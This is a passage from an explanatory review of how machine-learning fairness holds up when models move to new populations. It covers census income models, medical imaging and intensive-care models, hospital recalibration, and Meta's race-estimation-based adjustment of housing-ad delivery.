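Every method was more accurate when fitted by state. The national thresholds achieve almost perfect parity in the country as a whole, but individual states can still have gaps, because a gap in one direction in Ohio can offset a gap in the other direction in Georgia. Analysts therefore have to decide which population the criterion applies to before fitting anything.

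### A limit on the loss

If the new population can differ from the old one only by a limited amount, the loss of fairness is limited too. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) express this idea in formulas in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. They measure the difference between the populations separately for each group and assume that someone can put an upper limit on it.

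For covariate shift, the measure uses the weights ω that Kallus and Zhou applied to stop records, scaled to average 1 within each group. If the populations are the same, every weight is 1. The more the weights vary, the further apart the populations are. With β for the group's rate of favourable decisions in the source population, the bound for two groups is

parity gap in target ≤ parity gap in source + Σ over groups of √(β(1 − β) × variance of ω)

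When the population changes, a group's acceptance rate changes by the covariance between the weights and the decisions, which cannot exceed the square root of the product of their variances. The variance of a yes-or-no decision is β(1 − β), where β is the group's acceptance rate. This variance is largest at β = 0.5, so the acceptance rate can change most under rules that accept about half of a group.

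In the example, the weights for group a are 1.25 for graduates (50% divided by 40%) and 0.83 for everyone else. Their variance is 0.042, so the group's term is √(0.24 × 0.042) = 0.10. Group b's term is 0.13. The bound is the sum of the two terms, 0.23, and the actual gap in state 2 is 0.20.

The bound can also be far above the actual gap, because it ignores the direction of the changes. If skilled trades in group b had grown from 20% to 30% instead of shrinking, the rule would accept half of each group and the gap would be zero, but the bound would still be 0.23.

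In practice, the bound helps only a developer who has to guess how different the new state might be, because anyone with records of its residents' features and groups can count how many people the model accepts in each group.

For prevalence shift, the bound adds up the sizes of the changes in the groups' acceptance rates, regardless of direction, with each change calculated as in the hospital example. For the hospital it gives 0.12, which equals the gap that appeared. A more accurate rule has a larger difference between its true and false positive rates, so the same change in prevalence can move it further from parity.

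Equalized odds needs no bound under prevalence shift, because the error rates don't change, as Asiaee and Aryan later showed in more detail. Under covariate shift the error rates can change, and Chen and colleagues worked out a bound for equal opportunity. For each group, they find the lowest and highest true positive rates that any population within the assumed limit on the shift could produce, then take the largest possible difference between the groups. If group a's rate could be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.85 and group b's from 0.60 to 0.80, the gap is at most 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25. Finding each group's lowest and highest rates takes a geometric argument that gives no simple formula.

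They compared the bounds with real changes in the census data, using simple linear models, sex as the protected attribute, and a range of thresholds for each group. A statistical test suggested that features, above all race, change much more than income between states, while the share of high earners changes more than the features between years. They therefore applied the covariate-shift bounds to moves between states and the prevalence-shift bound to the move from 2014 to 2018. The results, given as charts, were mixed:

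- Between states, the bound for demographic parity was useful only for some of the thresholds.
- The bound for equal opportunity was above the real gap, as it should be, and came closer to it for the more accurate rules.
- Between years, the parity bound was too high but of the right order of magnitude.

Demographic parity can be as stable over time as Ding and colleagues found even if prevalence changes. As the hospital example showed, the gap hardly moves if prevalence changes by a similar amount in groups with similar error rates. In a single state, however, a model trained on 2014 data can be both less accurate and less fair by 2018, as Chen and colleagues show.

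### When one side lacks the protected attribute

A bound can only serve as a warning. To repair the model before using it in a new place, the developer needs some data from there, which usually lack outcomes and may also lack the protected attribute. *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes* (Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2019) proposed two methods for when only the source data have outcomes, one for when the protected attribute is available only in the source data and one for when it is available only in the target data. Both methods assume covariate shift and reweight the source records before training. They aim for equal average scores across groups, a criterion related to demographic parity.

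If only the source data include the protected attribute, the developer first computes the usual weights that make the source records resemble the target population. The method then finds the closest weights to these for which the weighted share of positive outcomes differs by at most δ between any two groups. Suppose positive outcomes carry 60% of the weight in group a and 40% in group b, and δ is 0.05. The method moves weight from positive to negative records in group a, and the other way in group b, until the two shares are within 5 points. Each group's total weight stays the same. A model trained on the reweighted records is less likely to score one group above the other, but nobody can check whether this holds in the target population, because its records don't show group membership.

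If only the target data include the protected attribute, the developer can measure the gap in average scores directly on the target records. The method trains the model, measures the gap and then changes the weights of the source records so as to reduce

prediction error on the reweighted source data + λ × squared gaps in average score on the target data

It then retrains the model and repeats the process. The weights affect the scores only through training, so each step requires calculating how a small change in one record's weight would change the finished model. A larger λ puts more emphasis on fairness.

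Coston and colleagues tested both methods on two problems. One was to predict which Americans have high medical costs, with a model trained on people earning less than the median income of $21,000 and applied to everyone else. The four groups combined race and sex. The other was to predict who will repay a mobile-phone loan, with a model trained in one East African country and applied in another, and with groups that combined sex and age. The loan data were modelled on a real lender's. AUC is the chance that a random person with a positive outcome scores higher than a random person without one. The gap is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of people above the decision threshold, in percentage points:

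| Method | AUC, medical costs | Gap, medical costs | AUC, loans | Gap, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target population | 0.800 | 27.7 | 0.658 | 14.5 |
| Moved without changes | 0.799 | 30.2 | 0.642 | 8.1 |
| Weighted to resemble the target | 0.786 | 21.1 | 0.639 | 7.2 |
| Weighted for fairness in the source only | 0.799 | 18.5 | 0.640 | 7.7 |
| New method, attribute in source only | 0.788 | 14.3 | 0.630 | 3.3 |
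| New method, attribute in target only | 0.708 | 3.4 | 0.639 | 4.4 |

The loan model was fairer when borrowed from the other country than when trained locally, so moving a model doesn't always harm fairness. Both new methods removed roughly half or more of the gap left by moving the model alone. The 3.4 in the medical data came with a deliberately extreme λ of 100 and a large loss of accuracy. Coston and colleagues created the medical test by splitting one national survey by income, so it involved no real move.

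Both methods require the same features and the same prediction task in both datasets. Islam, Chen and Cai (2024), in *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing*, drop this requirement. In their example, a bank's fraud records don't include race, but public mortgage records do. Their method converts both datasets to a common numerical form by pairing favourable outcomes in one with favourable outcomes in the other, although they belong to different people. It trains a predictor of race on the mortgage records and applies it to the bank's. It then trains the fraud model so that its output reveals as little as possible about the predicted race. They report smaller gaps between groups than earlier methods that lacked demographic records. The gain depends on whether the predicted groups match the real ones, and a bank without any records of race can't check that.

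### Self-training on new faces

Reweighting can't help if the target population contains kinds of people or images that the source data lack. An, Ding and colleagues (2022) tried to handle this case in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, using target data that have the protected attribute but no outcomes. They classified photographs of faces as male or female, with race as the protected attribute.

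The method relies on An and colleagues' assumption that small changes such as cropping, rotating or altering the colours link all photographs of people with the same sex and race, across both datasets, but don't link photographs from different combinations of sex and race. More exactly, for any small part of one of these groups, the photographs within reach of a small change must make up at least c times as much of the group as that part does, where c is above 3. A correct label can then spread from one photograph to its neighbours until it reaches the new dataset.

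The training goes in rounds:

1. The model learns from the labelled source images, with a penalty that keeps its error rates similar across races.
2. It then guesses the sex of the person in every image, source and target, and keeps only the guesses it is confident about.
3. It learns to give the same answer when someone crops or otherwise alters the image.
4. Combinations of race and guessed sex with few confident guesses get more weight in this step, so that the model doesn't improve only where it was already good.
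5. The improved model makes the guesses for the next round.

An and colleagues proved that the final equalized-odds gap is at most

2/(c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

Here γ is the largest difference in error rates between combinations of sex and race for the model that makes the guesses, and μ is how often the new model may disagree with that model. R is how often altering an image changes the new model's answer, in the combination where this happens most. With c = 5, γ = μ = 0.05 and R = 0.02, the gap is at most 0.10. The proof requires a guessing model that is already fairly accurate and fair on both datasets, and An and colleagues concede that nobody has one at the start. The repeated rounds are a practical substitute that the proof doesn't cover.

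They trained on a public collection called UTKFace and tested on another, FairFace. The gap is the average of the gaps in the two error rates, in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy, source | Gap, source | Accuracy, target | Gap, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 92.9% | 4.8 | 74.5% | 9.9 |
| Fairness penalty on source images | 93.2% | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| Penalty and ordinary self-training | 96.6% | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
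| Penalty and balanced self-training | 96.1% | 2.6 | 85.5% | 5.7 |

The fairness penalty halved the gap on the source images but did not reduce it on the target images. Ordinary self-training made the model much more accurate on the target images but no fairer. Giving extra weight to neglected combinations reduced the gap. One combination of older methods reduced the gap to 5.3, but its accuracy was only 74.6%. The new method's accuracy fell to 77.3% when cropping and flipping were the only alterations, so the choice of alterations matters a great deal.

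That choice is much harder for tables of data. An and colleagues also trained an income model on California's census records and applied it to the other states, with sex as the protected attribute. The model was fair in California but unfair elsewhere, as Ding and colleagues had found. Self-training with small random changes to the records improved fairness in most states and slightly improved accuracy. But the assumption that a chain of small changes leads to the right label can't really hold here, because the features don't determine the label. Two people with the same age, job and education can easily fall on different sides of $50,000, whereas a photograph usually shows whether a person is a man or a woman.

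### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Newer tests confirm that moves between states are unpredictable. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) includes income models moved between Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan. The models are large neural networks already trained on many other tables. The figures below give each model's accuracy for the group it predicts worst. This is not one of the four criteria, but it shows who is harmed by a move. TabPFN was fine-tuned without using group membership, while Fair-TabICL uses it to balance the groups in its data.

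| Move | TabPFN trained in the destination | TabPFN moved | Fair-TabICL trained in the destination | Fair-TabICL moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona to Massachusetts | 77.0% | 62.1% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Massachusetts to Michigan | 65.0% | 72.2% | 75.2% | 75.0% |
| Michigan to Arizona | 60.4% | 58.8% | 74.4% | 75.4% |

For TabPFN, the worst-off group lost 15 points in one move and gained 7 in another. Fair-TabICL barely changed in any of the three moves, and its overall accuracy after a move was slightly higher than TabPFN's, at 79.5% against 78.1%. This helps answer a question that Ding and colleagues left open, whether any method performs consistently across places. However, the evidence covers only three moves between three states, and Fair-TabICL needs the protected attribute in its source data.

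Taturyan and colleagues trained income models on California and tested them on 11 other states. Their method aims to keep the overall rate of favourable predictions at a fixed level whatever the racial mix, and it came closest to that level in every state. With group-fairness adjustments made during or after training, the rate fell as the share of white residents rose. The rate under their method still varied slightly, because states differ in more than racial mix. For the same reason, the decline under the other methods may partly reflect lower incomes in the whiter states.

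A test can also look reassuring because the adjustment did very little. In *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026), a model trained on data from California predicts who has public health insurance in eight states. Three established fairness methods gave almost the same results as the unadjusted model in every state. Coverage was nearly equal across groups in the raw data, so there was little to adjust. The paper's own method had the best ratio of error rates between the sexes in all eight states, but predicted poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, where coverage is much lower.

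Fairness gaps are less steady over time outside the census. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) follows a credit model over several test years. The demographic parity gap by race varied between about 0.01 and 0.03, and the equal opportunity gap between 0.01 and 0.08, with the largest changes in 2020 and 2021. Recalibrating the model for each group cut the parity gap by 0.026 on average without reducing accuracy. The researchers simulated the recession in those years, so the size of the changes depends on how they designed the simulation.

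*Failing on Bias Mitigation* (2026) uses real government records, including crime-prediction data. Adjustments that repeat records from small groups, or blend pairs of records into artificial ones, worked better when the training and test data were a random split of the same years. Results became unstable when the test data came from later years, which the paper attributes to policy changes and emergencies.

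## Skin and intensive-care models moved to new clinics

Two clinics rarely collect the same data. They use different cameras, attract different patients and may diagnose the same rash differently. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) moved two medical models to new settings, measured how their fairness changed, and tested which parts of the data differed (*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*).

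The first model names a skin condition from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It chooses among 26 common conditions and a category for everything else. The training data were 12,024 adult cases from a service that diagnoses patients remotely for 17 sites in two US states. The tests used 1,924 other cases from the same service, 1,843 remote cases from Colombia, and 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand. This is how often the right condition was among the model's top three guesses:

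| Age | United States | Colombia | Australia and New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.5% | 81.9% | 87.5% |
| 30–44 | 88.4% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| 45–64 | 88.9% | 74.7% | 68.4% |
| 65–89 | 87.8% | 69.0% | 66.2% |

The largest gap between age groups was 1.05 points in the US, 12.86 in Colombia and about 21 in the cancer clinics. Nobody had adjusted the model for fairness, and equal accuracy is not one of the four criteria, but anyone who tested the model only in the US would reasonably have called it fair. The Colombian data include only 226 patients over 65, so the true gap in Colombia could be about 7 points larger or smaller, but it would still be well above the US gap. The gap between men and women stayed small in Colombia, and the gap between skin types was about 6 points in both countries, though the US test set had only 53 patients with the darkest skin.

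The second model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay more than three days, using records from their first 24 hours. More than half of American hospitals with intensive care treat all critically ill patients in one unit, so a risk score has to work for very different patients. A Boston hospital with separate units made it possible to test this. The source population was 17,641 patients from its general units (medical, surgical and trauma), and the target was 10,442 patients from its two heart units.

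| Accuracy | General units | Heart units |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| Women | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Men | 79.2% | 80.7% |
| 18–29 | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| 30–44 | 82.8% | 84.2% |
| 45–64 | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| 65–89 | 76.6% | 77.2% |

The gap between the sexes rose from about 1 point in the general units to 2.7 in the heart units. The gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, so a report of its size alone would not show that the 45 to 64 group went from 5 points behind the youngest patients to slightly ahead of them. Schrouff and colleagues describe this as a change from under-served to over-served. An adjustment that favoured this group in the general units would favour the wrong people in the heart units.

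### Three conditions for a gap to carry over

Earlier research had worked out when a model's fairness must stay the same after it moves to a new site. Here S is the site (source or target), V is the set of inputs the model uses, and ⊥ means "is independent of". As before, Y is the outcome and A is the protected attribute.

For accuracy, patients with the same inputs must have the same chance of each outcome at both sites:

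Y ⊥ S | V

This is the covariate-shift assumption. It means that the model is wrong equally often for patients with the same inputs, but a group's overall accuracy can still change if its mix of inputs does. Suppose the model is right for 90% of sharp photographs and 60% of blurred ones. If 90% of older patients' photographs are sharp in one country but only 50% are in another, the model's accuracy for older patients falls from 87% in the first country to 75% in the second.

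For the demographic parity gap, each group must have the same mix of inputs at both sites:

V ⊥ S | A

The model then makes favourable decisions about the same share of each group as before. The income models did not meet this condition whenever a group's mix of jobs or education changed between states.

For the equalized-odds gap, the mix of inputs must be the same at both sites among members of a group who have the same outcome:

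V ⊥ S | Y, A

This condition holds in Asiaee and Aryan's outbreak, where a disease spread within one group without changing its symptoms, but the condition for demographic parity does not.

A gap can also stay the same by luck when its condition fails. To see which conditions hold, one can draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. For the skin model, age and sex affect which condition a patient has, and all three affect the photograph. Schrouff and colleagues add the site to the graph and draw an arrow from it to every variable that it changes directly. For a model that uses photographs, age and sex, the three conditions then work out as follows:

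| What the site changes directly | Accuracy | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of ages and sexes | holds | holds | holds |
| Only how common each condition is at a given age and sex | fails | fails | holds |
| Only how a given condition looks in photographs at a given age and sex | fails | fails | fails |

Guarantees for a fairness adjustment fitted at the source site therefore apply mostly when the new clinic differs only in its mix of patients.

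### Testing what has changed

The test examines one variable at a time and looks for a direct change, meaning one that changes in the variable's causes don't explain:

1. Draw the causal graph and list the direct causes of the variable.
2. Train a classifier to tell, from those causes alone, which site a patient comes from. Use it to give each patient a weight that is larger the rarer such patients are at their own site. After weighting, the causes have the same distribution at both sites.
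3. Compare the variable's weighted average at the two sites with a standard statistical test, and repeat this on many resampled sets of patients.

Suppose eczema accounts for 30% of cases among young patients and 10% among old ones at both clinics, but 80% of patients are young at the first and 50% at the second. Eczema then makes up 26% of cases at the first clinic and 20% at the second, solely because the patients' ages differ. With weights of 1/0.8 for young and 1/0.2 for old patients at the first clinic, and equal weights at the second, both age groups count equally and eczema makes up 20% of cases at each. If 20% of the second clinic's old patients had eczema instead, its weighted share would be 25%, and the test would detect a direct change, given enough patients.

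Photographs have too many pixels to compare one by one, so the test compares the predictions of a network trained on the source photographs. It can't detect differences that don't affect those predictions.

When Schrouff and colleagues compared the US data with itself, the test raised false alarms in 2% to 8.5% of runs, close to the intended 5%. They then removed many younger acne patients from one copy of the data, and the test correctly found changes in age and acne frequency but none in the photographs.

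All three parts of the graph differed between the US and Colombia. The median patient was 44 in Colombia and 40 in the US. Three of the 27 diagnostic categories differed in frequency after weighting by age and sex. The photographs of patients with the same diagnosis, age and sex also differed. For example, older women with seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, typically had five pictures in Colombia and three in the US, although this rests on 18 Colombian cases. Because none of the three conditions held, there was no guarantee that any gap would carry over. In the Australian and New Zealand data, 25 of the 27 categories differed.

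Higher disease rates alone can't explain the new gaps. In the cancer clinics, accuracy on seborrhoeic keratosis rose with age, and the largest gap between age groups was 32 points, compared with 4 in the US data.

In intensive care, the heart units had older patients, more men (65% against 50%), and different medical histories and treatments. The test found no direct change in laboratory results or in the share of long stays, but this is weak evidence that there was none. The classifier could tell the two kinds of unit apart 87% of the time from the patients' ages, sexes, histories and treatments, so few patients in one kind of unit resembled those in the other. A comparison based on so few patients can miss real differences. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to find problems in the data, not to certify that some part is unchanged.

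They also think their graph was missing the main cause, the reason for a patient's admission. That reason affects every other variable, but it was not in the data.

The test needs outcomes and protected attributes from the target population, which a new clinic tends to lack. Schrouff and colleagues call the required sample small, but they used 5,000 admissions from each side for one set of weights in the intensive-care test.

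### A fairness adjustment that backfired

The intensive-care model was worth adjusting because its accuracy differed by 7 points between age groups. Schrouff and colleagues adjusted its predictions after training, once for demographic parity by age and once for equalized odds by age. They tuned the adjustments on labelled records from the general units and used no data from the heart units.

| Gap between age groups | General units, adjusted | Heart units, not adjusted | Heart units, adjusted |
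|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity, when adjusted for it | 0.00001 | 0.066 | 0.078 |
| Equalized odds, when adjusted for it | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Accuracy, when adjusted for equalized odds | 0.8 points | 7 points | 11.4 points |

Both adjustments worked almost perfectly in the general units, where they were fitted. In the heart units, the demographic-parity adjustment had no detectable effect, since the change was within the variation between training runs. The equalized-odds adjustment tripled the gap it was meant to close, probably because the age pattern in the accuracy table reverses between the two kinds of unit, so correcting for the general units' pattern makes the heart units' pattern worse.

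### What a developer can still do

Most published remedies assume that only one thing has changed. Lipton and colleagues assume prevalence shift, and Coston and colleagues assume covariate shift. Another approach keeps only the inputs that satisfy the conditions above, but in both medical cases it would discard every input and leave a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

Fine-tuning on a few labelled records from the new site works better for mixed changes, but it gives no guarantee and requires a separate model for each site.

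Schrouff and colleagues retrained the skin model on the American and Australasian cases together, which roughly doubled the training set and added many cancers, and tested it again in Colombia. Overall accuracy held up better after the move. But the gap between age groups, counting only the model's first guess, barely changed. It was 11.4 points, against 11.5 for the model trained on American cases alone. The combined data differed from the Colombian data in new ways, such as how common cancers were.

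The remaining suggestions are mostly about how to run a project. Developers can collect data early from the places where they expect to use the model, and choose tasks where an unfair error does less harm, such as outlining a lesion instead of diagnosing it. They can also run the model alongside normal care without acting on its output, and keep measuring its fairness once doctors start using it.

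### Chest X-rays from Boston to Hanoi

Three moves are too few to show how often fairness fails to transfer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 neural networks on 357,167 chest X-ray images from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam. The networks were trained to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or no abnormality at all. They measured fairness by the difference between groups in the share of ill patients the model missed, which is equal opportunity with illness as the positive outcome.

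The 3,456 networks cover every combination of the four tasks, four ways of grouping patients (age, sex, race, and sex with race), six training methods, twelve settings and three random starts. One method was ordinary training. Two gave more weight to neglected groups, and two trained the network so that a second network could not recover a patient's group from the first network's internal representation of the image. The sixth was a general technique for making networks more stable.

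At the Boston hospital, ordinary networks missed enlarged hearts at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some of the fairness methods closed that gap with a similar AUC, but networks with smaller gaps in missed illness tended to have larger differences in calibration between groups.

Outside Boston, accuracy and fairness behaved differently. Networks with a high AUC in Boston reliably had a high AUC elsewhere. For fairness, Yang and colleagues calculated the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere, for each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping:

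- In eight combinations the correlation was 0.5 or more. For fluid around the lungs by age it was 0.98, so the fairest networks in Boston were also the fairest elsewhere.
- In three it was positive but weaker than 0.5.
- In five it was negative. For a collapsed lung by sex and race it was −0.50, so the networks that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

A developer who picks the network that is fairest on the home data would therefore choose well in about half of cases, and can't tell from that data which half. The test may also have been easier than a real move, because Yang and colleagues set decision thresholds separately for each dataset, which requires labelled images that a new hospital may not have. Only the Californian collection recorded race, so the results on race outside Boston come from that collection alone.

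They also split the gap at a new site into the gap at the old site plus the difference in how much the move harmed each group. In one example, a network trained to recognise healthy X-rays wrongly cleared ill men and women at rates only 0.1 points apart in California. In Boston the gap was 3.2 points, because the rate had risen by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Adjusting the model to close the Californian gap could not have prevented this, because that gap was already close to zero. Balancing the test images so that every group had the same disease rate reduced some gaps but left others, so differences in disease rates were only part of the cause.

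Yang and colleagues did find a better way to choose a network without any outside data, which was to pick those whose internal representation held the least information about the patient's group. On average, over 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, these networks had smaller gaps outside Boston than networks chosen for their small gap in Boston. More recent work makes this rule look less dependable. Gupta, Stanley and De Sousa Ribeiro (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, adapted one large pretrained X-ray model in several ways and found the largest gaps when they used its early layers, which held the least information about race. However, they compared versions of a single model, whereas the rule came from thousands of separately trained ones.

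*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six newer models, which learn from X-rays paired with written reports, on three datasets. Their accuracy still varied with age, more than with sex or race. All six were worse at spotting a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain. Drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the models were partly recognising patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. That cue may help little at a hospital that takes its X-rays earlier in treatment.

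Yang and colleagues point out that American regulators don't require companies to test such a model at an outside hospital before selling it. The review *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* warns that even a model that treats groups equally in another hospital's past records may behave differently once clinicians use it.

### How much local data a hospital needs

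The usual advice is to recalibrate a model at each new hospital, which means refitting the curve that turns its scores into probabilities. Small hospitals may not have enough patients for this. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a score for the risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days, which three hospitals in Tennessee already use. They recalibrated it by fitting just two numbers, a slope and an intercept, and compared the records available in an average year with the number that statistical guidelines require:

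| Hospital | Records required | Records available |
|---|---|---|
| Urban teaching hospital | 14,244 | 42,303 |
| First rural hospital | 16,461 | 3,187 |
| Second rural hospital | 15,299 | 905 |

At that rate the second rural hospital would need 17 years to collect enough. Pooling the three hospitals' records didn't help, because the urban hospital supplied 88% to 97% of them and the pooled curve was almost the same as the urban hospital's curve.

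The guidelines on sample size may be stricter than necessary in some places. Brown and colleagues also simulated hospital networks with intensive-care records and measured how far each recalibrated model was from perfect calibration, which scores 0. In the Northeast, three groups of smaller hospitals had only 1,158 to 1,842 records each, when the guidelines called for 3,555 to 4,645. Recalibrating on those records still improved the scores from about 1.0 to between 0.2 and 0.5. In the South, the smallest group had 3,242 of the 5,787 records it needed, and local recalibration worsened its score from 0.20 to 0.77. The main hospital's curve already suited those patients, so refitting it mostly added noise. Brown and colleagues did not measure fairness in these simulations, and fitting a separate curve for each demographic group would leave fewer records for each curve.

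Borrowing records from another hospital affects patient groups differently. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained intensive-care models on 1,000 patients from one of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 from another. At one hospital, adding records from any of the others raised accuracy for Black and white patients but lowered it for patients recorded as "other". Neither the number of a group's patients in the added data nor their similarity to the hospital's own patients predicted whether the group would benefit.

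A better predictor was whether the added data brought the share of a group that the model predicted to have the outcome closer to the share that actually had it. If 10% of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 30%, at least 20% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. To use this rule, a hospital needs to know the outcome rate in each group, but not necessarily which patients had the outcome.

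Tan and colleagues then held back 200 records to calibrate the models. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the worst or best choice of hospital:

| Patients | Worst choice, no calibration | Worst choice, calibrated | Best choice, no calibration | Best choice, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −4.1 | −5.9 | +4.2 | +3.4 |
| Other | −3.4 | −13.0 | +6.1 | +8.7 |
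| White | −3.4 | +1.2 | +2.3 | +2.8 |

They conclude that choosing data well and then calibrating generally works best, but the table supports this more clearly for white patients than for anyone else. When the hospital was a bad choice, calibration helped white patients and made things worse for the others. Small samples of those patients are a likely reason. One of the 12 hospitals had 42 Black patients out of 2,529, so a sample of 200 of its records would include about three.

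A hospital with too few records to refit a model can still choose among existing ones. Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, compared models of cancer recurrence after liver surgery across six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. Models were better calibrated at hospitals whose average outcome was close to that of the hospital where they were developed, with rank correlations of 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. The comparison requires only the average outcome from the new hospital. Repeating it for each demographic group would require each group's average, but the study did not examine fairness.

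It is also unclear where one population ends and the next begins. *Against reflexive recalibration* points out that researchers have no agreed definition of "local", and that patients in London probably differ more from those in North East England than from those in Paris. Separate curves for England and France could therefore fit worse than curves for patients grouped in some other way.

Some studies find a gap at the new site but can't show whether moving the model caused it. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* describes how to find out by testing the model at home and on outside data, then retraining it on the outside data and comparing the results. A gap that remains after retraining did not come from moving the model. Pall, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Machine Learning for Type 2 Diabetes Risk Prediction*,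 did only the first two steps. They trained a diabetes model on 15,685 people from one American health survey and tested it on 1.3 million from another. The AUC in the second survey was 0.742 for people under 40 and 0.607 for those aged 60 and over, but they did not report the same figures for the first survey. They couldn't compare racial groups because race was missing for 44% of the people in the second survey.

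## Housing ads on Meta: correcting for race that is inferred

The diabetes survey lacked race for 44% of the people in it, and many institutions have no record of race at all. To compare racial groups, they have to estimate race from something else. Meta built an adjustment to settle a housing discrimination case that estimates users' race from their surnames and postcodes, and uses the estimates to change who sees housing ads.

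### Why race is missing

Often the institution has never asked people their race, or few have answered. LinkedIn's voluntary survey covers only about 6% of its US members (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026, *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*). Health insurers don't know the race of most of their members, because collecting it is expensive and some people fear that revealing it will lead to discrimination (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*).

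In early 2026, American law still barred lenders from asking loan applicants their race (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). Mortgages are the exception, because a separate law requires lenders to collect and report race. A bank can therefore compare its mortgage decisions by race, but for car loans and credit cards it has to guess applicants' race.

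EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act of 2024 made an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, who may use such data to detect and correct bias if no other data would do, and must delete it afterwards. The EU has since amended the act, and the Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes a delay to some compliance requirements. The conditions for using sensitive data may have changed too.

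### From a surname and an address to a probability

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts from census figures on the race of people with a given surname, then updates them with the person's address:

P(race r | surname, place) = P(r | surname) × P(place | r) / (the same product, added up over all races)

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. One of them lives in a postcode that is home to 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the postcode rate gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the probability that this person is Black is 1.6/(1.6 + 0.6), or 73%.

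The formula assumes that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. Xin and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. If a large white family with this surname has lived in the postcode for generations, 73% is too high for all of them.

Regulators have based large cases on such estimates. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in its 2013 case against Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers, and the bank settled for $98 million.

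### Measuring the skew in an ad's audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses which users are eligible to see an ad, and Meta's algorithms then choose which of them see it. The algorithms favour users who seem likely to click, so the audience can be skewed by race or sex even if the advertiser's choices are neutral. In June 2022 the US government sued Meta over this, claiming that its housing ads violated the Fair Housing Act. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta settled by paying a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreeing to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

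Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the system works. It counts impressions, meaning the times an ad appears in front of a user, and computes two shares for each group g:

eligible ratio = impressions of any ad that eligible users in group g received in the last 30 days / impressions of any ad that all eligible users received in that time

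delivery ratio = impressions of this ad that went to group g / all impressions of this ad

The variance, which is not the statistician's variance, is half the sum of the differences:

variance = ½ × Σ over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Here is an invented ad:

| | White | Black | Hispanic | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Delivery ratio | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
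| Difference | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0 |

The differences add up to 0.24, and the variance is half that, 0.12. To match the eligible audience, Meta would have to move 12 of every 100 impressions from Black users to white and Hispanic users. At a variance of zero, the ad makes up the same share of the ads each group sees. This is a version of demographic parity, so Meta can check it without outcome data.

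Meta does need each user's sex and race. For sex, it uses what users say about themselves. For race, it uses BISG and assigns each user to the most likely group, with a threshold of 50%. The person in the example above is therefore counted as Black, as are the 27 white people among every 100 people with the same surname and postcode.

### Changing the bids

Whenever Meta can show a user an ad, it holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Each ad's score is

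total value = bid × estimated chance that the user will act + quality score

and the system multiplies the bid by a factor of its own. Suppose the bid is 5 and the quality score is 0.05. A user with a 3% chance of clicking gives the ad a total value of 0.20, and a user with a 2% chance gives it 0.15. If the system multiplies the bid for the second user by 1.5, the values are equal.

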